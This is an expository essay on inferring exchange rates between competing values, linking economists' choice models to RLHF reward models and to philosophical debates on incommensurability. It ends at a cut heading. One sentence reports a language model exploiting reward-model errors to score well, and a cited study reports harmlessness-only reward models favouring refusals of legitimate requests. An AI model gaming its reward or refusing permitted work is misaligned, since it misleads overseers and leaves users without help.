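# Inferring exchange rates between competing values from human trade-offs

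## Exchange rates between values and the weights in a reward model

An exchange rate between two values is the amount of one good that a person or a system would give up for one more unit of another, from a given starting position. A driver who pays a $4 toll to arrive twenty minutes sooner trades money for time at a rate of at least $12 an hour. The rate depends on the starting position, so the same driver might pay nothing on a free Sunday and far more on the way to a hospital. Economists have estimated such rates for decades, for goods as different as commuting time, clean rivers and a lower risk of death.

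The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots and other systems on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. One output may be more useful and the other safer, or one more honest and the other kinder. Training combines these goals into a single score, which implies exchange rates between them even if no one chose those rates.

### Training on pairwise judgments

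The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data by having people read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the better one. They use this data to train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a single score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

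The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small added layer that produces one number where the original would predict the next word. What ties that number to the human marks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic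 regression on reward differences. The same text adds that using this formula does not imply that human values are literally scalar.

In the last step, developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without this penalty, the language model finds responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

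Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, drops the separate reward model. Given a score r and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible language model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on the human marks. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, though an implicit one. The exchange rates are therefore still present in the language model's own probabilities, where they are if anything harder to find.

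### One score for many goals

Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses a landscape with many dimensions into one scalar function. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an idealised account of this compression, in which each comparison involves a list of qualities, such as factual accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, each with a weight that depends on the prompt and the responses. Such a weight, also called a scale factor, multiplies one objective's score before the scores of several objectives are added. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1, one point of accuracy makes up for the loss of two points of politeness, and this exchange rate changes if the weights change with the prompt.

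In some systems, engineers write the weights down. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how the planner in a self-driving car chooses a path using a weighted sum of scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. Wang also discusses the allocation of donated livers, where one candidate rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. That penalty is an explicit exchange rate between distance and urgency, and people can argue about it. Researchers studying such rules simulated hundreds of configurations, identified those that no other configuration beat on every count, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

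The exchange rate in a learned reward model comes from the training data and isn't written down where people could debate it. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part, or both parts of a public dataset of human comparisons. In one example, a user asks for an email address. The harmlessness-only model scores a refusal higher because it treats the request as a privacy violation, while the helpfulness-only and mixed models score the informative answer higher.

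On average, the harmlessness-only models picked the refusal 99% of the time on test prompts where refusing is right, but picked the answer only 6% of the time on prompts from the same test that deserve one. Tanwar and Atanasova do not describe this as an exchange rate, but it can be read as one in which, after training on harmlessness data alone, almost no amount of usefulness outweighs even the appearance of harm. Mixing the data changed the rate considerably. On an easy set of ordinary chat comparisons, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 18% of the time and the mixed models 88%.

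The data mixture does more than set the weight, though. Of the test items that at least one kind of single-goal model got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, a loss that the balance between the two goals doesn't fully explain. These models were also very small by current standards, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to large systems than its size.

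### Reading a rate from choices

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from real choices such as whether to pay the toll, from stated preferences, which are inferred from answers to hypothetical questions. The annotator judgments used to train a reward model fall somewhere between the two, because the annotator makes a real choice between two real texts but does not have to bear the consequences of the response.

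Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to gain something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. In the simple model below, the two are equal for small changes, but they often differ widely in survey answers.

That model is the random utility model. It assumes that a person choosing among options attaches to each one a utility of the form

U = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise

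and takes the option with the highest total. The x's are the attributes of the option, the b's are their weights, and the noise stands for everything the researcher cannot observe. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve. The probability of choosing A over B is then exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weighted sum in place of r. Economists call this the binary logit. Rawat traces the line of descent from the choice models that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to the log-odds in DPO. So a reward model is, in its statistics, a choice model of the kind transport and environmental economists have long used, with a neural network where they would put a short list of attributes.

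The exchange rate follows in one step. Suppose attribute 1 changes by a small amount Δ₁ and attribute 2 by Δ₂, and the person is exactly as well off as before. Then b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ = 0, so

Δ₂ / Δ₁ = −b₁ / b₂

The rate is the ratio of the two coefficients, with a minus sign because one attribute goes up while the other goes down. When attribute 2 is a price, the ratio is willingness to pay for one more unit of attribute 1. For utilities that need not be linear, *Calculating Marginal Welfare Measures* gives the rate as the slope of utility in the attribute divided by its slope in cost, with the sign reversed. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* describe it as generally a ratio of coefficients. Health researchers call the same quantity the marginal rate of substitution, and according to *Reporting Quality of Marginal Rates of Substitution in Discrete Choice Experiments*, it is the common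 way to express what patients would trade between features of a treatment.

In a made-up reward model, each point of helpfulness adds 0.6 to the score and a harmful incident subtracts 3, so one incident offsets 3 / 0.6 = 5 points of helpfulness. A response with helpfulness 8 and an incident scores 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. A harmless response with helpfulness 3 also scores 1.8, so the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If the harmful response had helpfulness 9 instead, it would lead by 0.6, and 65% of annotators should prefer it.

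Doubling both coefficients, to 1.2 and 6, leaves the exchange rate at 5 but raises the predicted share from 65% to 77%. The coefficients' shared scale reflects how consistent the choices are. It cancels out of the ratio, so researchers compare ratios across studies rather than raw coefficients.

We can infer two less obvious consequences of the example from the formulas. First, the exchange rate also applies to risks, because reinforcement learning raises the average score. A way of answering that causes an incident one time in ten lowers the score by 0.3 on average, and half a point of helpfulness is enough to offset that, even if no annotator ever considered a one-in-ten risk. Second, training can turn a mild majority preference into something close to a rule. Suppose the language model at first writes two responses equally often, and one of them scores 0.6 higher. With β at 1, the ideal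 trained model writes the higher-scoring response 1.8 times as often as the other, which matches the 65% of annotators who preferred it. With β at 0.1, it writes that response about 400 times as often. A small error in the exchange rate can therefore reverse nearly all of the behaviour if it changes which response scores higher.

Errors are likely. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the ratio method has a substantive problem even in ordinary economic use. Any ratio of coefficients is difficult to estimate, partly because both coefficients are themselves estimates, and if the denominator could plausibly be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. A reward model also takes in text and has no coefficient labelled "helpfulness", so finding its exchange rate requires scoring pairs of responses that differ in one respect at a time and comparing the gaps. The resulting rate may hold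 only near those examples. It also may not match any actual person's, since, as Rawat points out, pooling many evaluators' marks yields one score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined them.

### Three things people mean by "incommensurable"

A common objection to calculating exchange rates between values is that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six ideas that philosophers have attached to the word. For exchange rates, it helps to distinguish between values that have no common unit, options that have no ranking, and a person's refusal to compare.

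In Chang's recommended sense, pleasure and fairness are incommensurable if no scale with units measures both. Nobody can say, for example, that the fairness of a progressive tax is three times as valuable as the pleasure of eating blueberry pie. Without a shared unit, people can still rank two things by importance or say that one is better by a rough margin. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes. A reward score is a similar stipulated currency, so the lack of a natural unit does not by itself prevent fitting one.

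Incommensurable options are a different matter. Here neither option is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. Wang uses Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Improve one option slightly, say by letting him contribute a little more to the war. If the two had been equally good, the improvement would settle the matter; if he is still torn, they were not equal. Wang insists that this relation holds between options and not between objectives. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may have no trouble ranking every basket of them. The trouble for reward models is that a single global score presupposes a complete ranking. Any two responses come out as better, worse or tied, and there is no fourth result for the student's predicament. (Some philosophers deny that there is a fourth result to record,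 and put such cases down to vagueness or ignorance.)

A person can refuse to compare two values whether or not they have an underlying ranking of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone offers a married person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The typical response is indignation. Raz argues that a person prepared to put a price on companionship is not capable of having it. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since people who gave up companionship for money would then be acting against reason.

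Survey researchers often encounter such refusals. They call a zero, a refusal or an extreme reply a protest answer when it rejects the question instead of reporting a valuation. A non-trader is a respondent who never gives up any of one attribute, whatever the researcher offers in return. An annotator who must choose one of two responses cannot record a protest, so the refusal either drops out of the data or appears as a run of one-sided choices, which is consistent with any sufficiently large weight.

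### Four attempts to measure human trade-offs

Researchers studied human trade-offs for purposes other than building reward models, and those purposes shaped their methods. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk for $1,000 a year, the VSL is $10 million. Economists wanted this figure so they could say how much a safety rule may reasonably cost for each death it prevents.

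Contingent valuation is a survey method meant to estimate what a good is worth to the public when there are no purchases to observe. Researchers describe the good, such as an unspoiled coastline, and ask people what they would pay for it.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Two years at a weight of 0.5 therefore count as much as one healthy year. Health economists needed this measure to decide which treatments to buy with a limited budget, because some treatments lengthen life and others only make it more bearable.

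A taboo trade-off is an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money. A sacred value is one that its holder says may not be traded for ordinary goods at any exchange rate. Psychologists began to study these trade-offs to find out why people so often respond to such offers with anger instead of a counter-offer.

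## What choices can determine about the weights

In wage studies, price surveys, health valuations and reward modelling, researchers infer the weights that would explain people's choices. Economists say that data identify a quantity if no two different values of it could have produced the same data. When they don't, a bigger sample does not help, and the researcher needs to ask a different kind of question or add an assumption.

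### Weak preferences and careless answers

Take the random utility model again, but leave the amount of noise open and call it τ. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B as the logistic function of

(u(A) − u(B)) / τ

and then set τ to 1 "for simplicity". The usual Bradley–Terry formula has the same choice built in. No data could contradict it, because doubling all the utilities and doubling the noise leaves every probability where it was.

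Suppose one annotator cares a lot about accuracy but skims the responses, so the utility gap between two responses is 4 and the noise is 4. Another cares mildly but reads closely, so the gap and the noise are both 1. Both annotators choose the more accurate response 73% of the time, and no number of comparisons like this one would tell them apart. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose make the general point that estimation recovers only the product of the weights and a scale, which falls as noise rises. Noisier choices therefore produce smaller coefficients.

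Exchange rates are ratios of weights, so multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves them unchanged. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives the example of an income effect that multiplies a traveller's sensitivity to money, time and changes of train by the same factor, and so does not affect any willingness to pay.

Reinforcement learning, however, uses the size of the score gaps. By the formulas in the previous section, careless annotation means that training shifts the language model less towards the better responses. With the drift penalty β at 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 when the score gap is 2. If hasty labelling shrinks the gap to 0.5, the factor is only 1.6, although nobody's values have changed. Developers can compensate by lowering β, but only if they notice the problem.

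*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists four ways to make a closely related model of choice estimable: fix one coefficient, express utility in known units of money, fix the noise parameter, or bring in information from elsewhere. Fixing a number by convention does this without showing who chose carelessly. To learn that, researchers need a calibration reward function, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In practice, this means having some comparisons whose true scores they already know.

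### Pooling people with different noise

Reward models usually learn from many annotators at once, and then noise in the choices can affect the exchange rate too. For example, one group might give up one point of politeness for a point of accuracy, while an equally large group would give up four. The logistic curve is nearly straight for close comparisons, so a model fitted to everyone's choices roughly averages the two groups' coefficients. If both groups are equally noisy, the pooled rate is 2.5 points of politeness per point of accuracy. If the second group is five times as noisy as the first, its coefficients shrink to a fifth of their size and the pooled rate falls to 1.5. If the first group is five times as noisy instead, the rate rises to 3.5.

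Pooling therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, perhaps without anyone intending it. Consistency can come from careful reading or from a crude rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

Could developers estimate each annotator's noise and correct for it? *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each worker a reliability between −1 and 1, where 1 is a perfect annotator, 0 is a spammer who labels at random and −1 is an adversary. The data depend only on reliability times the difference in reward, so one can multiply all the rewards by a constant and divide all the reliabilities by it without changing the fit. The paper fixes the scale by convention, after which the workers' relative reliabilities mean something. (The same algebra permits a constant of −1. An honest crowd and a crowd of saboteurs with the opposite values would leave identical records,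 so someone has to assume that most workers mean what they mark.)

This correction assumes that all workers share one underlying set of rewards. Hess and Rose argue that if workers also differ in what they value, researchers cannot separate random differences in noise from random differences in taste. Several economists had reported separating them with models in which each person has a random scale as well as random weights. Hess and Rose show that these models are rearrangements of ordinary ones in which the weights may vary together, and that any better fit comes from more flexible assumed distributions. They allow that researchers can separate noise from taste by tying noise to something measured, such as a feature of the respondent or the task, or by estimating it jointly with answers to other questions.

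Even when an exchange rate is well measured, its cause can remain unclear. If richer travellers pay more to save an hour, it may be because money matters less to them or because time matters more. Hess shows that these are different models that imply the same willingness to pay, and that choices can distinguish them only if we assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

Noise also varies with the question. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that standard models explain random choice entirely by how far apart the options are in utility, even though some pairs are harder to compare than others. An exchange rate is a ratio of two coefficients, so noise cancels out only if it affects both equally. An annotator can see at a glance which response is longer but may need ten minutes to find out which is more accurate. Noise then shrinks the coefficient on accuracy but not the one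 on length, so the fitted model will trade away too much accuracy.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that when evaluators' attention varies, the Bradley–Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. The information a label carries about the reward gap also scales with the square of the evaluator's attention, so a label given at a tenth of full attention carries about a hundredth of the information.

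Asking for ratings instead of choices replaces one difficulty with another. Some annotators keep their ratings within a narrow band of a 0–100 scale, others use all of it, and their baselines differ. *PEBS* (2026) notes that pooling ratings without recording who gave them mixes up these habits with real differences in reward.

Pooled choices may not fit any set of scores. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of the pooled judgments favour response 1 over response 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. This can happen even if every individual has a consistent ranking. To fit these judgments, the preferred response in each pair would have to score about 0.69 higher than the other, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model that distinguishes responses more finely can run into more of these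 cycles, because it no longer treats the responses in them as the same.

### Weights depend on ranges

A coefficient's size also depends on the units of its variable. In Hess's example, recording a fare in pence instead of pounds divides its coefficient by 100 and changes nothing else. Most people would spot that, but they are more likely to miss the same effect when an objective has no familiar unit and someone rescales it according to how much it happens to vary.

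In its simplest form, the multi-attribute utility theory in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's classic text *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) scores each objective from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, then weights the scores and adds them. An objective's weight, or scale factor, is the value of moving it from its worst level to its best. The question of whether rent is more important than commuting time therefore has no answer until the ranges are specified. If the flats on offer cost between $1,000 and $1,050 a month and the commutes run from ten minutes to ninety, most people should put nearly all the weight on the commute, even if their budget is tight.

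Decision analysts therefore elicit swing weights. They ask a person to imagine an option with the worst level of every objective, and to choose which objective to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. If the range of an objective doubles and each unit is worth the same as before, its weight relative to the others should double.

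When Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber varied the ranges experimentally in 1993, participants adjusted their importance judgments too little. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that weights responded better to the ranges when the method required people to think about them, as explicit trade-off questions do, than when people only rated importance. People seem to report a general sense of how important safety or money is, whatever the range in front of them.

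Official procedures still have people judge the importance of attributes without specifying how much those attributes differ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the description of an exercise for setting US organ-allocation weights. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which matters more, all else equal. A participant who pictures a difference of fifty miles is answering a different question from one who pictures a thousand.

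Standardizing scores, a routine preprocessing step, can introduce the same problem into a reward model. Suppose a helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 2 across the developers' dataset, and a safety score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The developers divide each score by its standard deviation and add the results with equal weights, which looks neutral. In the original units, the weights are 1/2 = 0.5 for helpfulness and 1/0.1 = 10 for safety, so one unit of safety offsets 20 units of helpfulness.

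Suppose the developers then add a batch of adversarial prompts, and the standard deviation of the safety scores rises to 0.2. The safety weight drops to 5 and the exchange rate to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about safety and the configuration file still specifies "equal weights". To keep the old rate, the developers could double the weight on the standardized safety score, or freeze the original standard deviations as part of the definition of the weights. This example is inferred from the theory and doesn't describe a particular developer, but the arithmetic applies wherever someone standardizes objectives before adding them.

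Zilberstein and colleagues also rescale their objectives to run from 0 to 1 before fitting weights. But their participants see the original quantities, such as years of life gained and deaths per year, so each answer concerns a definite amount.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have a language model guess the likely minimum and maximum of each feature. They then draw imaginary outcomes from those ranges and have a labeller compare them in pairs that differ on at most two features. The guessed ranges determine which trade-offs the labeller sees, and an exchange rate learned from imaginary extremes may be wrong for ordinary cases. A bad guess does not directly rescale the fitted weights, because they apply to the raw features.

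### Wins and losses on single prompts

Besides trade-offs between qualities of a response, training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts, since improving its answers to one question may worsen its answers to another. The standard data for training are ordinal comparisons, which record which of two responses to a prompt is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these comparisons cannot settle the trade-offs between prompts, because no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could reach.

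The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on these and all other comparisons of responses to a single prompt, but one prefers Model 1 because she thinks the first prompt matters more, while the other prefers Model 2 because he thinks the second does. Their labelled datasets are identical, so any algorithm must give them the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

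Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. On one, a model corrects a dangerous medical error, and the correction is worth 100 units of utility. Its rival does slightly better on the other two, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2 units. The rival wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall.

A second result in the same paper shows what is missing from ordinal data. Given some standard axioms, including that the developer can rank any two models, a preference over models corresponds to a reward for each response to each prompt. That preference determines the rewards up to one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. The constants don't matter because they cancel, as they do in DPO. But ordinal data would fit just as well if each prompt had its own multiplier, so it can't show how much each prompt matters.

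Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the frequency of a choice into the size of a reward gap. If the noise were identical for every prompt, this would recover strength of preference, and the theorem, which assumes noise-free labels, would not apply. Whitfill and Slocum object that the frequency of a choice doesn't measure its importance. Annotators will nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling slip to the same response with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns the two improvements about the same gap.

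The formula handles large differences in importance badly. A choice frequency of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, and 99.99% implies 9.2. Telling these two frequencies apart takes at least hundreds of comparisons, yet the second gap is only twice the first. If the spelling slip is worth 0.2 units and the medical error 100, the true ratio is 500. The formula also overestimates the gap for the slip, because the two texts are otherwise identical and so are easy to compare.

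Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually compare any two responses only once, which is too few times to compute how often one is chosen over the other. This objection is less persuasive, because a reward model generalizes across similar pairs, so a thousand single comparisons of accurate with inaccurate answers can stand in for a thousand repetitions of one comparison. The objection about importance would remain even with perfect frequencies.

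Training can't produce the best response to every prompt at once, partly because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If it could, knowing which response won each comparison would be enough, because improving the response to one prompt would never require a worse response to another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation comparisons through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. The run improved some comparisons at the expense of others, with no information about which mattered more.

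The difficulty in the proof seems to be that no question spans two prompts. The paper's title suggests cardinal data as the remedy, meaning numbers that express how much better one response is. But a labeller who compares whole models gives an ordinal answer, and that answer immediately distinguishes the two developers in the proof. Whitfill and Slocum use such judgments as their standard of correctness in one experiment, where the two models differ on only three prompts. They estimate that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two real chatbots, so they instead ask what people would pay for the better response.

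Lotteries could also work if they compare outcomes across different prompts. For example, the developer could choose between a certain fix for the spelling slip and a small chance of a fix for the medical error. If the developer is indifferent when the chance is 0.2%, the medical error matters 500 times as much. A series of either-or questions can find the chance at which the developer is indifferent. A lottery between responses to the same prompt would not help, because it would only show how those responses are spaced relative to each other. The two developers in the proof agree on all such lotteries and still disagree about how much each prompt matters.

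Even when a reward model has the right gaps between scores, training can discard them. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their score differences by the spread within that group. A prompt whose sampled responses differ only in punctuation can therefore change the model as much as one where some responses are dangerous. *GOPO* (2026) goes further and replaces the scores with ranks, on the grounds that the magnitudes of rewards learned from ordinal data are not trustworthy. This is a reasonable response to noise, but it discards all information about the relative importance of prompts.

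### How many comparisons the weights require

Finding the weights takes few answers if utility is a weighted sum and the questions are well chosen. Zilberstein and colleagues study this case for a person with d objectives. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any of the person's choices, so they require the weights to sum to 1 and look only for their proportions.

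When someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, that choice rules out every set of weights that would score B higher. A good next question cuts the region of remaining weights near its middle, so that either answer eliminates a lot of it. Questions chosen at random do this badly. In simulations with six objectives, they had not reached the target accuracy after 250 comparisons, while a method that chose questions to cut near the middle needed at most about 50.

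A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons any method needs. Each comparison has three possible answers (A, B or a tie), so Q comparisons can produce at most 3^Q different records. To find the weights on d objectives to within a small error ε, a method must distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) candidate sets of weights, so Q must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). With six objectives and an error of 0.05, there are about 20⁵ = 3.2 million candidates. Since 3¹⁴ is about 4.8 million, the minimum is around 14 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Making the error ten times smaller would add only about ten comparisons to that minimum.

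Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm has a weaker guarantee. The expected number of comparisons grows with d² × log²(1/ε), times a further logarithmic factor. In practice it needed far fewer comparisons than this suggests. Their study of heart-transplant priorities used about 40 per person for six objectives.

The guarantee assumes error-free answers. When Zilberstein and colleagues simulated noisy answers, a rival method with a nearly optimal guarantee lost the most accuracy, and their own method had 30% less error. But at the highest noise level they tried, their method's error could approach 0.35, when the target was 0.05. A few dozen human answers can therefore leave the weights quite uncertain, even if the same number of error-free answers would determine them.

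If a researcher doesn't assume a weighted sum, and assumes only that more of any objective is never worse, the number of questions needed can become impractically large. Consider the outcomes that do well on exactly half of the objectives and badly on the rest. None of these is at least as good as another on every objective, so learning that a person likes one implies nothing about the others, and the researcher may have to ask about each. There are 20 such outcomes with six objectives, 184,756 with twenty, and about 138 billion with forty. Zilberstein and colleagues use this to prove that finding the best outcome for even two people with arbitrary utilities of this kind can require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with d.

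The proof uses extreme preferences that few real people have, in which a person values certain combinations fully and all others at zero. A neural reward model falls between the two cases. It is far more flexible than a weighted sum, and it can learn from a feasible number of comparisons only because it treats similar responses alike. Where training comparisons are sparse, the exchange rate it applies comes more from this built-in notion of similarity than from annotators' choices.

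## Arguments that some options have no exchange rate

The methods described so far assume that a person has an exchange rate for researchers to find. Many philosophers, and some economists, think that certain pairs of options have no exchange rate. Their best-known argument began in decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the classic text on multi-attribute utility.

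### The small-improvement argument

Applied to Sartre's student, who must stay with his mother or leave for the war, the argument has three premises:

1. Neither leaving nor staying is better than the other.
2. Leaving by a slightly safer route is better than leaving by the original route.
3. Leaving by the slightly safer route is still not better than staying.

If leaving and staying were equally good, the safer route would be better than staying, just as adding a coin to one of two equal piles makes it worth more than the other. That contradicts premise 3, so leaving and staying are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

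People can be unable to rank two options even when the stakes are low. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) compares a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul. A traveller who can't rank the two trips probably still can't after learning that the flight to Reykjavik will serve a better meal.

Under this argument, a large improvement could still settle the choice. The student should presumably leave if the crossing were almost certain to succeed and his mother had devoted neighbours, and he should stay if the crossing would almost certainly drown him. But there is no point in between where the two options exactly balance, so they have no exact exchange rate.

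### Ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability

Most of the dispute is about whether premises 1 and 3 are true or only seem true. Perhaps an exact ranking exists and the student doesn't know it. Ignorance surely explains many hard comparisons, including those of an annotator who hasn't checked which response is accurate. But Wang points out that the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still be torn. A defender of the ignorance view has to say that the student is missing a fact about value, and it is hard to say how he could ever discover it.

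In his chapter of the same book, John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. He models vagueness with sharpenings, precise ways of drawing a line that ordinary usage leaves blurred. A claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Leaving is better on some sharpenings and staying is better on others, so neither is definitely better. Making the route slightly safer changes which option is better on only a few sharpenings. On this view, premises 1 and 3 are not definitely true.

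Broome once defended this view with the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it isn't definite that leaving is not better than staying, then leaving is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, in which Elson cares only about spending his holiday in a large country. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely large if he is choosing between France and Ireland, but that it definitely isn't if he is choosing between France and China.

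Broome's remaining argument is partly that the case for leaving should get steadily stronger as the student's route gets safer, even while the choice remains unclear. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings of "better than". If leaving were instead definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to staying across a range of routes, every route in that range would compare with staying in the same way.

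Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) supports this with a chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hack. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change of one kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that "comparable with" is vague, so the argument may be no better than the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else.

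Chang's objection to the vagueness view seems stronger. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and no question remains. But if the student stipulates that leaving is better, Chang argues, he still faces the question of how the two options compare. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this to anxiety about high stakes. She replies that the question also remains for a teacher deciding which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, where little depends on the answer. Whether readers find this convincing depends on whether they share her sense that the question is still open.

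Joseph Raz, who made the small-improvement test famous in 1986, concluded that such options are incomparable. He thinks a person can still choose reasonably between them because there are good reasons for each. Chang holds that no choice between truly incomparable options can be justified, which is one reason she argues for a fourth relation.

Only the ignorance view implies an exact exchange rate in cases like the student's. The other three views allow for a range of small changes that would not settle the choice.

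### Refusing to price a friendship

Raz gives the example of a married person offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He holds that part of being a spouse or a friend is believing that companionship and money are incomparable. This claim is separate from the small-improvement argument.

In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) reconstructs the argument that friendship and money can't be compared. A billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve, and she refuses. Her refusal expresses high regard for the friendship, so she can't believe that it is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. If she believed it was worth more, she should also be glad to buy friendships, and Eve's would be a bargain at $99.99. But people who won't sell their friends don't usually try to buy them either. By elimination, she must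 refuse because she believes that friendship and money can't be compared.

This can distinguish such a refusal from an infinite weight, though neither author proposes it as a test. Someone who put infinite weight on friendship would refuse every offer to sell it and accept every offer to buy it, while someone who thinks friendship is not for sale would refuse both. A survey that asks only about selling can't distinguish the two people because both would refuse.

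Raz also has to explain why people often give up friendships for money. Many move away for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant at the suggestion. Many people who would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen accept higher pay for work that exposes them to one. Raz answers that these exchanges are indirect. Work and friendship are both parts of a life and compete legitimately for a person's time, whereas taking cash for not seeing someone treats the relationship as merchandise. If he is right, a rate estimated from wages may be accurate for choices between jobs but fail to predict how the same people respond to a direct offer of cash.

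Chang accepts for the sake of argument that friends must refuse to trade their friendship for money, but denies that they must believe the two are incomparable. A friend can think that a friendship is worth more than one dollar. And someone who had never considered the philosophical question could answer it wrongly and still have friends. These objections to requiring the belief seem right, but a refusal can still express loyalty without indicating a price, which is what matters most for measurement.

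Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in the 1990s, that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it serves no practical purpose. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily think about what they owe to each person, not about which of the two has more value in total. According to Andersson and Herlitz, Anderson thinks two goods can't be compared when they meet the relevant standard in very different ways, neither way is categorically superior, and there is no gross difference in how well each good does in its own way. Because of the last condition, she doesn't have to say that a great novel and a bad limerick are incomparable.

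Chang replies that people sometimes need the comparisons that Anderson calls pointless. Anderson thinks it would be foolish to rank all works of art by intrinsic merit, but a museum with money for one painting has to rank at least two. The reply is even stronger for public agencies and AI developers, who have to choose between policies whether or not they compare them.

### Money pumps

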